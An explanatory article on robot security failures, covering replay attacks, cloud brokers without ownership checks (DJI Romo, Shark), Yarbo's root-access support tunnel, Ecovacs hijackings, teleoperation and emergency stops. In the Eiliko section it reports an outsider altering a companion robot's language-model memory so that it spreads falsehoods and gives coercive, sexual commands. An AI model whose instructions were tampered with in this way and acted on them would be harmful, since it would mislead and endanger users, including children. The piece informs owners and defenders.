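A handheld remote sends a radio message for each button press, and a receiver in the robot turns the message into an action. If "forward" always produces the same message, an attacker can record it and transmit it again later. This is called a replay attack. Encryption alone does not prevent it, because the attacker does not need to understand the message.

Changing codes, usually called rolling codes, prevent simple replay. The handset and receiver share a secret key, and each keeps a count of button presses. For every press, the handset calculates a new code from the key and the count. The receiver does the same calculation and accepts only codes it has not yet reached, including some later ones in case the button was pressed out of range. A recording has no effect because the receiver has already passed the code it contains. As with the Bluetooth keys, each handset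 needs its own secret key.

The best-known study of this problem, *A Security Analysis of Radio Remote Controllers for Industrial Applications* (Andersson, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2019), examined remotes from the seven most common makers, used to control cranes, drills and mining machines. Computer Weekly reported that recorded messages stayed valid indefinitely. The team, from the security company Trend Micro, could also forge new commands, misuse the emergency stop, pair their own transmitter with a machine and reprogram the remotes.

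In some tests, researchers switched a machine back on after its operator had pressed the emergency stop. TrendAI's summary of the study, *Attacks Against Industrial Machines via Vulnerable Radio Remote Controllers*, attributes this to private radio protocols that were decades old and designed to guard against accidents rather than attacks.

The 2019 results describe industrial equipment of that time and don't show how many home robots have the same flaws. At least one recent humanoid, the G1, has a comparable problem. In December 2025, three Darknavy researchers presented their work on its handheld remote at the Chaos Communication Congress, a hacker conference in Hamburg. They found no encryption and only a very weak identity check, according to heise's *39C3*. They could control other people's robots by guessing a short identifier, without touching the robots or knowing the pairing password.

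Unitree replied that it could fix the handset flaw only in its next generation of hardware. If that is right, the robots already sold will keep the flaw. The researchers say there are more than 50,000 of them, and heise cites no other source for the figure. In one respect, this flaw is worse than the Bluetooth flaws, which Unitree could at least try to fix with new software.

An owner may also be unable to regain control with the handheld controller. *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* describes a demonstration for a Yicai Global reporter in which a Darknavy researcher took over a Unitree humanoid in about a minute. The robot stopped responding to its controller, then rushed at the reporter, swinging its fist.

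In 2019, Trend Micro recommended rolling codes, firmware upgrades and open standards such as Bluetooth Low Energy. UniPwn and UniBLEed both used Bluetooth Low Energy. A maker that uses an open standard may not need to invent its own protection, but the standard doesn't help much if the maker leaves out the protection it offers.

### What short range limits

A radio link's short range mainly limits how many people can attack a robot and how many robots they can reach. An intruder on another continent cannot send a Bluetooth message to a robot in someone's home. Laskov (2026) notes in *Hacking Unitree G1 humanoid robots* that both of Laflamme's attacks on the G1 required the attacker to be close. An attacker using these methods would have to visit every target's home, unless the robots infected one another.

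That kind of spread is unlikely between houses at present, because few households have a Unitree robot and fewer have a neighbor who also has one. Paganini is more concerned about warehouses, laboratories and campuses, where dozens of robots may work close together. Apartment buildings could become similar settings if home humanoids sell well.

Limited radio range gives less protection to a household that someone is specifically targeting. Radio passes through walls, and a Bluetooth range like the HOBOT window cleaner's is long enough to reach neighbouring homes and parked cars. The attacker may also need to be nearby only once, because after gaining root access they can install a program that connects to them over the internet and lets them control the robot from anywhere.

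Some short-range radio channels can also be attacked from far away. Many of the industrial remotes that Andersson and colleagues studied could be programmed from a computer, so an attacker who broke into that computer over the internet could alter the remote's firmware.

Owners can do only a little about this. After UniPwn, Mayoral-Vilches advised them to put their Unitree robots on a separate Wi-Fi network and disable Bluetooth. But he also said, "You need to hack the robot to secure it for real," so disabling Bluetooth was beyond most owners.

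## How can one cloud flaw expose every robot of a model?

One cloud flaw can expose every robot of a model if the maker's server checks that a sender is a genuine customer (authentication) but not that the robot belongs to that customer (authorisation). Unitree made this mistake in the service that decrypted keys for the G1 EDU, but an attacker still had to be near the robot. If the server that carries commands lacks the ownership check, the attacker can be in another country.

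*Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) quotes Edwin Shuttleworth of the security company Finite State, who tests companies' systems by attacking them. He calls the missing check a common design mistake, in which a system broadly trusts anyone who has logged in.

### An example with three robots

Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe own the same model of robot vacuum, and all three robots use one message broker, with separate topics for each robot's commands and position.

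Ana logs in with her own password, and the broker verifies it. If that is the only check, she can subscribe to every topic and receive messages from Ben's and Chloe's robots. She can also publish "go to the bedroom" on the command topic for Ben's robot. The broker forwards the message, and the robot drives to the bedroom.

A per-robot permission rule changes this by limiting each login to its own robot's topics.

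| Ana's request | Login check only | Login check and per-robot rule |
|---|---|---|
| Read her own robot's position | Allowed | Allowed |
| Command her own robot | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read the position of Ben's robot | Allowed | Refused |
| Command Ben's robot | Allowed | Refused |
| Subscribe to every topic at once | Allowed | Refused |

If three owners have one robot each, there are nine possible pairings of owner and robot, but only three are legitimate. Without the rule, all nine work. For a fleet of *n* robots with one owner each, *n*(*n* − 1) pairings work that should fail. With 7,000 robots, that is about 49 million.

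The rule has to cover reading and commanding separately. If the broker restricts only commands, Ana can still watch Ben's home. The broker or another server also has to enforce the rule, because a check inside the phone app doesn't stop someone who writes a different app.

Finally, each owner and robot needs a separate login, or the broker cannot tell them apart. Hookii's mowers shared a login and Yarbo's robots shared a password, so both failures were more basic than a missing rule.

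### DJI Romo, February 2026

The Romo is the first robot vacuum from the Chinese drone maker DJI. Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer in Barcelona, wanted to steer his with a PlayStation 5 controller. He used an AI coding assistant to work out how DJI's app communicated with its servers, then wrote his own program and logged in with his own robot's token. The servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums in 24 countries (Lichtenberg, 2026, *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*).

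DroneXL (2026) traces the exposure to DJI's message broker, which had no access controls on its topics. Any client with a valid login could read the traffic from every device, and Azdoufal's program collected more than 100,000 messages in nine minutes. The title of TBPN Digest's *Sammy Azdoufal found a master key in his DJI vacuum* (2026) is misleading, because Azdoufal had an ordinary customer's token. Any other customer's token would have worked as well, so DJI could not have solved the problem by cancelling his.

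The exposed data included live camera images, microphone audio, cleaning routes and floor plans. The servers also revealed each home's IP address, which can show the home's approximate location. In a demonstration for The Verge, a technology news site, Azdoufal found a journalist's Romo by its serial number. According to Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army*, he could see that it was cleaning the living room with its battery at 80%, and he produced an accurate map of the house from another country.

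Azdoufal could also command the robots. He says in The Verge's original report, reposted as Digitpatrox's *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*, that he tested remote control and the live camera and microphone with a friend. The evidence that he could drive a robot and watch through it therefore comes from a test with someone who had agreed to it, although the evidence that he could read data covers the whole fleet.

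The flaw exposed robots even though DJI had encrypted the connection between each robot and its servers and stored room maps on the robot instead of in the cloud. The encryption worked, but it only protected messages on their way to the server. The broker there passed readable copies to any client it had accepted.

Storing maps locally did not protect the camera, because the robot sends new images whenever the server passes on a request for them. An intruder with access to that live channel does not need stored files. It is doubtful that local storage protected even the maps, since Azdoufal could watch the robots map each room and could build a complete floor plan from what they sent. DroneXL, however, regards it as a real protection for them. Encrypting the video between the owner's phone and the robot, as Matic does, would have kept it unreadable even if the broker was badly configured.

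DJI closed the hole with two automatic updates, on 8 and 10 February. The company says it found the fault in an internal review in late January and that two outside researchers also reported it, according to DroneDJ's *DJI fixes ROMO security bug that exposed thousands of homes*. But DJI had not applied the first update to all its servers. Shortly after a spokesperson told The Verge that the company had fixed the problem, Azdoufal showed that thousands of vacuums were still sending him data.

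At least one other flaw was still open on 17 February, and The Verge agreed not to describe it while DJI worked on a fix. DJI later paid a researcher $30,000 but did not say which finding the payment was for. The company emphasized data privacy when it launched the Romo 2 line in September, according to *DJI launches new robot vacuums with an eye toward data privacy* (Campbell, 2026).

Reports differ on how many devices Azdoufal reached. Most give about 7,000, Tom's Hardware's *Robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* gives roughly 6,700, and TechSpot gives more than 10,000. According to TBPN Digest, the largest figure includes about 7,000 vacuums and another 3,000 DJI portable power stations, which used the same servers. The 6,700 figure is probably a less rounded count of the vacuums.

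TBPN Digest also describes the 7,000 robots as nearly every Romo in use. The number was small because the product was new and DJI did not sell it in the United States. The flaw itself would not have limited an intruder to 7,000 robots if DJI had sold a million.

### Shark, July 2026

Shark's vacuum cleaners show that giving every robot its own certificate is not enough. A security researcher known as tokay0 extracted the certificate from a Shark vacuum he had bought. SharkNinja, the maker, had set the certificate's permissions so broadly that its holder could read and send messages for any Shark device in the same AWS region, a geographical group of Amazon data centres.

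Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares the system to private inboxes, one for each vacuum, in which anyone with one vacuum's certificate could also send commands to the others. Separate certificates are designed to stop someone from posing as another customer's robot, but tokay0 could send the commands under his own robot's identity.

An intruder could do more harm with Shark vacuums than with the Romo, because a feature in the vacuums ran instructions from certain cloud messages with root access. The intruder could therefore reprogram a robot as well as drive it. Shuttleworth describes a chain of three weaknesses. Poor protection of the robot's start-up and debugging functions let someone with physical access extract its credentials. The cloud service then accepted those credentials for other people's robots, and those robots ran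 the instructions they received. Shuttleworth warns that a company testing only one of these parts could miss how serious the weaknesses were together.

The first step required physical access, but only to one robot, which the attacker could buy. Everything after that worked over the internet.

tokay0 tested the attack on vacuums he had bought himself. With credentials from the first, he took control of a second, which was a different model, and watched its live camera feed. According to CyberInsider (2026), he also showed that he could control a vacuum's movement. The robots he examined stored the home's map and its Wi-Fi password, which was in readable form.

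He then watched the traffic in one AWS region for 24 hours and counted 1,517,605 Shark serial numbers. Of these, 673,816, or about 44%, gave a reply linked to the command feature. A reply suggests that a robot had the feature but does not prove that an attack on it would have succeeded. Vacuum Wars' *Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher* (2026) points out that tokay0 saw these devices communicating with the cloud service and did not test or break into each one. Some coverage nonetheless treats 673,816 as the number of vulnerable vacuums.

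The figure also omits how many robots had certificates that would have let their holders send commands to others. It estimates only how many robots might have accepted a stranger's commands. CyberInsider reports that another Shark vacuum, running older firmware, had stricter permissions. tokay0 wrote that it was difficult to estimate the number of affected devices and even harder to find which ones had the faulty certificates. Owners would have been at risk even if few robots had them, because an attacker needed only one to reach a whole region.

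The real number of robots at risk could be higher than 673,816, since he watched only one region for one day, or lower if some robots that replied would have rejected a harmful command. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the research does not identify which countries' vacuums were in that region.

SharkNinja took much longer than DJI to act. According to tokay0's account in Tom's Hardware, he reported the flaw on 1 March, and the company promised to finish its work by 10 July. He published on 13 July, while the flaw was still open, and SharkNinja fixed it on 20 July by narrowing the permissions in its own AWS account. Owners waited about 20 weeks for the fix, although it required nothing from them. Until then, Malwarebytes could only advise them to disable remote control or disconnect the vacuum from Wi-Fi if they did not need its smart features.

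### Eiliko, October 2026

An intruder can also tamper with a robot by changing what it says. Eiliko, a small companion robot made by Energize Lab, talks with children and adults using a large language model, the type of AI behind chatbots. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Verge, again with Azdoufal. He could read 13 million conversations from about 68,000 robots, apparently every one in active use.

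The service had also used the conversations to build profiles of its users, including more than 31,000 children. The profiles recorded names, birthdays, relationships and personality traits, alongside email and IP addresses. One noted that a 52-year-old woman "currently feels isolated". A fraudster could use such details to choose victims. Azdoufal could also search the conversations by keyword, and searching for "suicide" returned passages in which users asked about death.

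To check that the access was real, a Verge reporter bought an Eiliko in August and talked to it for ten minutes. Azdoufal had the full transcript within minutes. In it, the reporter asked the robot whether it shared what it heard, and it answered, "Your secrets are safe with me." LiFO's *Το ρομπότ που άκουγε τα μυστικά των παιδιών είχε 13 εκατομμύρια συνομιλίες* (2026) identifies the reporter as Sean Hollister.

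Azdoufal then remotely changed the robot's memory and how its language model responded. The robot began calling the reporter Martha and claimed that the reporter's parents had died in a car accident. It also insisted that the Earth was flat. When the reporter mentioned a teacher who disagreed, it replied, "Your teacher is wrong, the Earth is flat, I verified it myself". Boero (2026), in *Un robot jouet IA très mignon épinglé*, describes this as hijacking the robot's personality.

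The altered robot still warned against getting into a stranger's car and avoided endorsing a false claim that vaccines cause autism. But in a later test, after Azdoufal made further changes, it gave sexually explicit and coercive commands. A language model's tendency to refuse harmful requests is therefore a poor substitute for controlling who can change its instructions.

Some of the defences designed for moving robots don't stop this kind of tampering. Speed limits and obstacle checks have no effect on speech. Signed updates may not help either, because an intruder can change a robot's stored memories without replacing its firmware. An owner can switch off a vacuum that starts chasing the dog, but a young child may not realise that anything is wrong with a companion that gives bad advice in its usual voice. Denning and colleagues included emotional distress in their list of harms in 2009,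 when the toys they tested could not hold a conversation.

The published accounts describe Eiliko's flaws less precisely than those of the Romo and Shark vacuums, so it is unclear whether the same missing check caused them. As with the vacuums, an outsider could reach other people's robots through the maker's service. Azdoufal said an attacker could alter the whole fleet at once, but he demonstrated the changes on only one robot. Energize Lab did not answer questions about the findings.

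### Demonstrated access and known crimes

Researchers found the three flaws of 2026, and there is no public evidence that criminals used any of them. In 2024, however, strangers hijacked Ecovacs robot vacuum cleaners in people's homes.

| Case | What researchers demonstrated | Publicly known criminal use |
|---|---|---|
| Ecovacs, 2024 | A way around the PIN that protected the camera and controls | Hijackings in at least three homes |
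| DJI Romo, 2026 | Data from about 7,000 vacuums; control and live video tested with a friend | None |
| Shark, 2026 | Control of a second purchased vacuum | None |
| Eiliko, 2026 | Access to 13 million conversations; altered memory and speech in one robot | None |

The absence of known crimes is only moderately reassuring. DJI told DroneDJ that the unusual activity it found came "largely" from security researchers and that it saw no evidence of misuse. But DJI was reporting on its own servers, and "largely" leaves some of the activity unexplained. Someone who only watched through a camera might also leave no sign the household would notice.

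Criminals could use a fleet for extortion as well as for spying on individual homes. The lawyer Hengesbaugh, in *Thought for the week*, suggests that they might demand money from a manufacturer by threatening its customers, for example by turning off thermostats in winter. The example is hypothetical, and Hengesbaugh does not describe a case of this happening to a robot maker. But even a small chance of such an attack adds to the expected harm from a fleet-wide flaw.

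ABC News' *Hackers take control of robot vacuums in multiple cities, yell racial slurs* (2024) describes one of the attacks on Ecovacs robots. Daniel Swenson, a lawyer in Minnesota, was watching television on 24 May 2024 when his Deebot X2 began making strange noises. In the app, he saw that a stranger was using its camera and remote control. Swenson reset the password and restarted the robot, but it started moving again almost at once, and a voice shouted racist abuse through its speaker in front of his 13-year-old son.

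On the same day, another X2 chased a dog around a home in Los Angeles while someone shouted abuse through it. Five days later, a third Ecovacs robot shouted slurs at its owner in El Paso until he unplugged it. Nobody has established how many robots the attackers broke into. Swenson thought his family was lucky that the intruder had made noise, because a quiet one could have watched them without their knowledge. The robot was meant to play a warning sound when somebody viewed its camera, but an intruder could disable it remotely.

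The most likely cause is stolen passwords combined with a badly designed PIN check. Ecovacs told Swenson that an unauthorised person had obtained his account details, with "a high possibility" of credential stuffing. In credential stuffing, criminals try usernames and passwords stolen from one website on others, which works when people reuse them. Ecovacs said it found no evidence of a breach of its own systems.

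A four-digit PIN was supposed to protect the video and remote control even if someone stole the password. Only the phone app checked the PIN, not the server or the robot, so an intruder who bypassed the app also bypassed the PIN. The security researchers Dennis Giese and Braelynn Luedtke had warned Ecovacs about this and described it publicly in December 2023, five months before the attacks.

This explanation fits most of the evidence, but nobody has proved it. It doesn't fully account for the robot moving again after Swenson changed his password, unless the server left the intruder's existing session open. The researchers had also found a Bluetooth flaw that gave complete access to an X2 from more than 100 metres away. ABC News considers that flaw an unlikely cause, since the affected homes were in cities far apart.

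Credential stuffing is slower than exploiting the flaws in the Romo and Shark systems because it gives an intruder one account at a time. The missing PIN check, however, was a fault in the service that all the owners relied on. Ecovacs said it had fixed the problem, but Giese told ABC News that the repair was inadequate. CISA's *ECOVACS lawnmower and vacuum vulnerabilities* (2025), an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists a flaw of the same type, in which the user's device performs a check that the server should make. It dates the repaired cloud service to 17 December 2024, nearly seven months after the attacks.

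## Why do makers keep their own access to robots they have sold?

Makers keep access to robots they have sold mainly so their staff can find and fix faults remotely. Some also use it to steer a robot through chores it cannot do alone, or to collect data for training its software. An outsider who gains this access gets the maker's powers over the robot, which usually exceed the owner's. The best-documented case is Yarbo, whose yard robots had a support tunnel that owners could not close.

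### What makers and owners gain

A Yarbo robot weighs about 200 pounds (90 kg), which makes it hard to send back for repair. Yarbo told The Verge that without remote diagnosis, it would take longer to solve safety, connection and service problems, especially where nobody could easily inspect the machine (Hollister, *Yarbo says it will remove the intentional backdoor*, 2026).

Some customers had already benefited from remote access. In *What information does yarbo have access to?*, a discussion on Yarbo's forum, one owner said support staff had fixed a stuck drive motor remotely, apparently by sending new firmware. The owner had switched the robot off beforehand, not realising that staff needed to connect to it.

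The person who started the discussion was less pleased. Yarbo had replied to a support request by saying it was "remotely diagnosing the problem", and the owner had not known that it could. When another owner asked about this by phone, support staff said they could read the robot's logs and status but could not drive it or watch its cameras live. The owner with the repaired motor suspected that staff could drive the robot, because it seemed to have moved. These recollections are weak evidence of what the staff did, but they show that customers had to guess what access the company had.

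Makers can also use their access to fix security flaws, as DJI and SharkNinja did, without waiting for owners to act.

None of this requires a permanently open login on every robot. A technician can often work from a log file that the owner sends. If that fails, the owner can open a connection for an hour and close it afterwards. A permanent connection mainly saves time and effort, because the technician does not have to wait for the owner. This helps when a heavy machine has stopped in the middle of a lawn, but it is a much smaller benefit than being able to repair the machine remotely at all.

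### The Yarbo support tunnel

Yarbo's robot is a motorised base on tracks that owners fit with attachments for mowing, clearing snow, blowing leaves or trimming edges. Andreas Makris, one of the two researchers behind UniPwn, began examining its software in March 2026.

Each Yarbo robot opened a tunnel from inside the home to a relay server, much as a robot connects to its message broker, and the company's technicians could reach any robot through that server. AHA!'s *CVE-2026-7413* (2026) describes the tunnel as a hidden back door with root access. Yarbo had not documented it, owners could not turn it off in the settings, and it survived factory resets and ordinary firmware updates. If an owner deleted its files, the robot restored them.

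Every robot had the same root password. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7414* (2026) states that owners could not change it. Makris said instead that owners could set a new password, but the next firmware update would restore the old one.

The two flaws were much worse together because the shared password gave an intruder the valid login needed to use the tunnel. AHA! rated the tunnel's severity at 7.2 out of 10, partly because of that login requirement, while INCIBE rates the shared password at 9.8. A third flaw, in Yarbo's message broker, let an intruder find particular robots.

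Yarbo later attributed the problems mainly to "historical design choices". AHA! found the tunnel in firmware dated April 2026, so Yarbo was still distributing it a month before the disclosure.

### Control from another continent

In *A hacker ran me over with a robot lawn mower*, written for The Verge, Hollister (2026) describes two demonstrations. In the first, Makris showed him a map of Yarbo robots and took over one that was mowing a field in upstate New York. Makris steered it with an on-screen joystick while its camera showed the surroundings, including a white house. Hollister does not mention any consent from the household.

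The second took place at the home of Matt Petach, a retired network architect who had given permission. Makris, who was in Germany, nearly 6,000 miles away, took control of Petach's mower both while it was idle and while it was working. Hollister then lay down in its path to see whether it would stop. It climbed onto his chest and pinned him to the ground until Makris backed it off.

As precautions, they kept the blades off and drove the robot in reverse, so that its tracks would reach Hollister first. The test showed that a stranger overseas could drive a heavy robot into a person. It is weaker evidence about the robot's obstacle detection when it moves forwards, which may work differently.

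Makris also said that an intruder could start the blades and could remotely release the emergency stop after somebody had pressed it. He did not demonstrate either in the test. Both are plausible for someone with root access, but his statement is the only evidence for the claim about the stop button and for his warning that an intruder could use the robot to attack other computers.

The evidence that personal data was exposed is stronger. Makris could see owners' email addresses, Wi-Fi passwords and exact locations. Hollister drove to one of the locations and found the mower in the garden. Its owner, Wayne Yu, confirmed that Makris had his Wi-Fi passwords. Makris also counted 12 Yarbo robots within 3 kilometres of a major power plant, including one that seemed to belong to a nuclear security analyst.

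Reports give several figures for the size of the fleet, but they mostly count different things:

| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| About 5,400 | Robots on Makris's map of the United States and Europe |
| More than 11,000 | Robots he was tracking worldwide |
| More than 10,000 | Users, by Yarbo's own account |

TechSpot reports that Yarbo had sold its robots in more than 30 countries, and ZeroPath (2026) gives the company's figure for users. The best estimate of how many robots the flaws exposed is 11,000, although Makris took control of only a few. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-7413* (2026) names only the Lawn Mower and the Lawn Mower Pro, but the flaws probably affected the snow blowers and trimmers too, because every attachment uses the same base.

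Makris published his findings on 7 May, 25 days after first contacting Yarbo. Researchers often allow about three months, and publishing sooner can help criminals as well as owners. He told Hollister that he could find no security contact at the company and that its support staff had dismissed his warning. Yarbo suspended the tunnel within a day of publication, so the publicity worked, but a longer private exchange might also have worked. CISA's *ICSA-26-162-01* (2026), published in June, reports no known criminal use of two related flaws in Yarbo's app and cloud service.

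### How Yarbo changed its position

| Date in 2026 | Yarbo's position on the tunnel |
|---|---|
| Before 7 May | It is a safe feature that only Yarbo's engineers use |
| 7 May | Owners will be able to approve, see and revoke access |
| 8 May | Yarbo has suspended it, and will bring it back for authorised staff with the owner's permission |
| 9 May | Removing it completely would harm support, but owners might be able to opt out |
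| 11 May | Yarbo will install it only if the owner asks |

At first, Yarbo assured Makris that his robot remained "completely secure and under your exclusive control". But Yarbo had a working support tunnel, so his control was not exclusive.

On 8 May, Yarbo co-founder Kenneth Kohlmann accepted that the main technical findings were accurate and apologised. In that statement, Yarbo (2026) promised to record who used the tunnel, when and why, along with the support job number. It also said engineers had made the robots restore deleted files to protect important software from accidental damage, and conceded that this made the remote-access software hard for owners to remove.

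That explanation is credible, because many devices repair their own files. There is no evidence that Yarbo built the tunnel to spy on customers. But the tunnel was a back door, and an outsider with the password could use it regardless of why Yarbo built it.

Hollister (2026), in *Here is Yarbo's promise to fix the robot mower*, pointed out a weakness in Yarbo's new plan to limit the tunnel to authorised employees. The company had said this limit was already in place before Makris showed that it was not. Hollister asked why customers could not decide whether their robots had a tunnel at all.

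Three days later, Kohlmann said that they could. By default, the robot might hold a setup program that did nothing until the owner started it, then created a temporary tunnel for one use. Kohlmann expected owners to try sending a log file first. This arrangement would keep nearly all the benefits Yarbo had cited for the permanent tunnel, but add some delay. It would not help an owner whose robot was too broken to run the setup program, but such a robot might not be able to keep a tunnel open either.

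Not all customers wanted the maker to have less access. Under the apology on Yarbo's forum, one customer asked whether the changes would slow responses to open support requests.

### Was the promise kept?

Yarbo has reported closing the old tunnel, but there is no public confirmation that it has built the version that owners install by choice. The company has published two undated progress reports since the apology. In the first, Yarbo (2026) reported that it had cancelled the tunnel's shared credentials, shut down the server side of the connection, and replaced the old root passwords. An intruder with the old credentials could therefore no longer get in that way.

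Neither report mentions an opt-in installer or states that Yarbo has removed the tunnel software from every robot. Yarbo's guide to its app settings describes a switch for recording logs to send to support, but no switch for remote access. This is only weak evidence that the company has not delivered the installer, because the guide may be out of date or the installer may be somewhere else.

Outsiders will struggle to verify Yarbo's changes. Kohlmann said each robot would get its own root password, which Yarbo would not give to the owner. That is a sensible defence against intruders, but it also stops owners from looking for a tunnel themselves. Kohlmann suggested that Makris might be able to check the changes.

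The evidence is better for Yarbo's repairs to its broker, which had the same fault as the broker in the example of Ana, Ben and Chloe. Markus Lassfolk of the security company Truesec reported the fault separately to CISA. NVD's *CVE-2026-10557 Detail* (2026) describes a single broker login that was built into Yarbo's phone apps and was the same for all users and robots. CISA warned that removing this login would not be enough, because anyone with another stolen login could still reach the whole fleet unless the broker checked ownership.

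Yarbo announced in its second progress report that each robot now has its own certificate and that users can send commands only to robots they own or have permission to use. In June, CISA advised customers to install app version 3.17.4 or later, but Yarbo lists these protections under app version 3.18.6 and robot firmware 3.13.11. The fixes probably arrived in stages, so an owner who stopped updating at 3.17.4 may not have all of them.

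### Updates as a control channel

A maker that can install firmware can control a robot without a support tunnel by reprogramming it. Even if Yarbo has removed its tunnel from every mower, a later update could put one back, so an owner who accepts automatic updates still has to trust the company.

Remote-access tunnels and software updates carry different risks. A technician can use a tunnel to act on one robot immediately, perhaps without a colleague knowing. An update normally goes through some testing and reaches many robots in the same form, which gives outsiders a chance to examine it. But a bad update can affect thousands of robots before anyone notices.

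A single update can change several parts of a robot. Yarbo's *Hotfix Update*, a post on the company's forum, describes firmware 3.13.7, which corrected the automatic lights, fixed a fault that could send the robot into areas the owner had marked as forbidden, and included important security fixes. The firmware installed itself once the robot was switched on and connected to the internet, so an owner who wanted the security fixes also had to accept the new route planning.

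This repair was welcome. But earlier updates came through the same channel, and according to Makris, they restored the shared root password on robots whose owners had changed it.

In May, Yarbo asked owners who had taken their robots offline to reconnect them, install an update and then disconnect again if they wished. The company could change its own servers without the owners' help, but the old password and the tunnel software were stored inside each robot and could not be replaced without a connection. Yarbo promised to tell these owners when the update was ready, and said that staying offline until then would not affect their warranty.

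This was reasonable advice. An intruder could not reach a disconnected robot over the internet, and Yarbo had already suspended the tunnel, which made reconnecting less dangerous. The company later estimated that an update took about 30 minutes. Owners who never planned to reconnect had less to gain from the update, although somebody on their home network might still have been able to use the old password. Changing the Wi-Fi settings might not be enough to take the robot offline, because it can also use a 4G connection.

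A maker could avoid the problem by publishing signed firmware that owners copy to the robot themselves, by cable or from a phone. The robot would still check the signature, and the owner would still have to trust the maker's software. But the robot would not need an internet connection, and the owner could wait a few days to see whether other people had trouble with the new version. Many owners, however, would never install it.

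### Unitree's reports and the Go1 tunnel

A robot can also send information to its maker without anybody logging in. This is called telemetry, and it helps engineers notice a failing battery or a faulty update across a whole fleet, often before customers complain.

*Cybersecurity AI*, a September 2025 study of Unitree's G1 humanoid, found that the robot sent telemetry to two outside servers every five minutes without notifying its user. The data included sensor readings and the state of the robot's software services.

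The researchers measured when the robot sent these messages and where they went. They also called the robot a "covert surveillance node", which goes further because it implies a purpose. A company maintaining its robots would collect much of the same information, and Alias Robotics, which led the study, had a commercial interest in a dramatic description. A robot with cameras and microphones could also send pictures and sound, but regular status reports do not show that it was doing so. Whatever Unitree's motive, it is fair to criticize the company for not telling users, since they could not object to something they did not know about.

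The same reports could matter much more when the robot belongs to a police force. According to IEEE Spectrum, police in Nottinghamshire, England, had begun testing Unitree's Go2 robot dog. Makris worried that an intruder could use UniPwn to plant software in a police robot. A police force would also have good reason to ask what its robots were sending their maker.

The Go1, an older Unitree robot dog, had a remote connection more like Yarbo's tunnel. AHA!'s record of the flaw, published in March 2025, describes an undocumented back door that used a remote-access service called CloudSail. The back door gave complete control of the robot to the manufacturer, or to anyone else with the right key. As with Yarbo, the existence of the channel does not prove that Unitree used it to watch customers. Owners were in danger because they had not been told about the connection and outsiders could obtain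 the key.

### Human operators and the 1X NEO

Teleoperation is harder to replace than a support tunnel because the remote operator does part of the robot's work. When a housework robot cannot load a dishwasher, a log file will not finish the job, so a person has to take over.

1X's humanoid robot, NEO, depended heavily on remote operators when orders opened in October 2025. The company's chief executive, Bernt Børnich, told the Wall Street Journal that buyers in 2026 would have to accept that operators could see into their homes, because the company needed their data to improve the product. When an operator completes a chore, the robot's software can learn from the recording. Homes vary in furniture, lighting and clutter in ways that a laboratory cannot easily reproduce.

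The argument for human help in the early years is strong. Without that help, 1X would have to delay the robot until it could do most chores alone, or sell one that often failed. Customers who need help now, such as people with limited mobility, might reasonably prefer a robot with an operator to no robot. Teleoperation should become less common as the software improves, and 1X already presents it as the exception.

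The need for training examples is a weaker argument for unlimited access. 1X can get examples from volunteers or paid testers, and an owner who wants help with the dishwasher has not necessarily agreed to let the company keep the recording. Separate permissions for help and for training would let owners accept one and refuse the other.

1X limits the service in several ways. Besides approving each session and seeing NEO's ears glow blue, owners can choose when sessions happen and mark rooms as no-go zones, and software can blur people in the operator's view. These measures make the service much more transparent than Yarbo's tunnel was, but each depends on how well 1X built it.

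| Limit | What it should prevent | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Owner's approval | An operator connecting uninvited | Only the phone app checks for approval |
| Scheduled session | Staff looking in at other times | The connection stays open afterwards |
| No-go zone | The robot entering a private room | The camera sees in through an open door |
| Blurred people | An operator recognising someone | The software misses a face, or leaves a family photograph visible |
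| Blue ears | A secret session | An intruder's software turns the light off |

Some of these failures have happened in other robots. Ecovacs relied on its phone app to check a PIN, and intruders could silence the sound meant to warn people about the robot's camera. Although these cases do not show that NEO has the same faults, they are a reason for 1X to enforce the owner's approval inside the robot and to wire the light so that software cannot switch it off while the camera is sending pictures to an operator.

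Even if every limit works, a stranger is still looking around the home. The operator may see medicines, letters or an expensive watch, and could be dishonest even if the company is not. The owner's consent also does not cover everyone present. A visitor, a cleaner or a child may not know what the blue ears mean, and only the account holder can refuse the session.

An owner can limit what the operator sees by booking sessions when nobody is home and putting private papers away first. But this makes a tidying robot less convenient, and it leaves nobody in the house to supervise while the operator controls a machine that can open doors.

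## Should an emergency stop depend on a remote channel?

An emergency stop should not depend on a remote channel, because a weak signal or an intruder could disable it. A remote stop is still a useful addition, especially when nobody can reach the robot. For most home robots, the safest main stop is a switch on the body that cuts power to the motors. A humanoid is harder to stop safely because it needs power to stay upright.

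### Three ways to stop a robot

A power switch disconnects the motors from the battery, so it works whatever the software is doing. A software button may look identical, but pressing it only signals a program, which then has to stop the motors. A remote stop command travels by radio or over the internet, and usually a program in the robot has to act on it too.

| Problem | Switch that cuts motor power | Button that signals the software | Stop command by radio or internet |
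|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder controls the software | Still works | May do nothing | May do nothing |
| The link drops | Still works | Still works | Never arrives |
| Someone jams the signal | Still works | Still works | Never arrives |
| Nobody can reach the robot | No use | No use | Works if the link does |

Jamming means transmitting radio noise strong enough to drown out a signal. It doesn't require a password or any knowledge of the robot's software.

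A remote stop can bypass the robot's main software if its receiver controls the power directly. *Athena* (2026) describes a tracked rescue robot with an emergency-stop board that switches the power when it receives a radio message. The researchers switched it a thousand times in each of five settings, including through a building wall, and it worked reliably. An intruder who took over the main computer should not be able to block this kind of stop.

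### When software controls the button

Stretch 4, a wheeled robot with one arm, has an illuminated stop button on its head. Pressing it makes the firmware block the robot's movements. Hello Robot's *Stretch 4 Safety Guide* warns that the button is "not equivalent to an Emergency Stop" on industrial equipment, and that the company does not guarantee its safety. The guide also says the robot is for researchers and lacks the certifications for consumer use at home.

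On Hello Robot's forum, the user olaghattas asked how to set and release this stop remotely, and learned that a software service could do both. This is convenient for a researcher, but an intruder with the same access could release a stop that someone in the room had just set. Makris said the same was possible on Yarbo's mowers.

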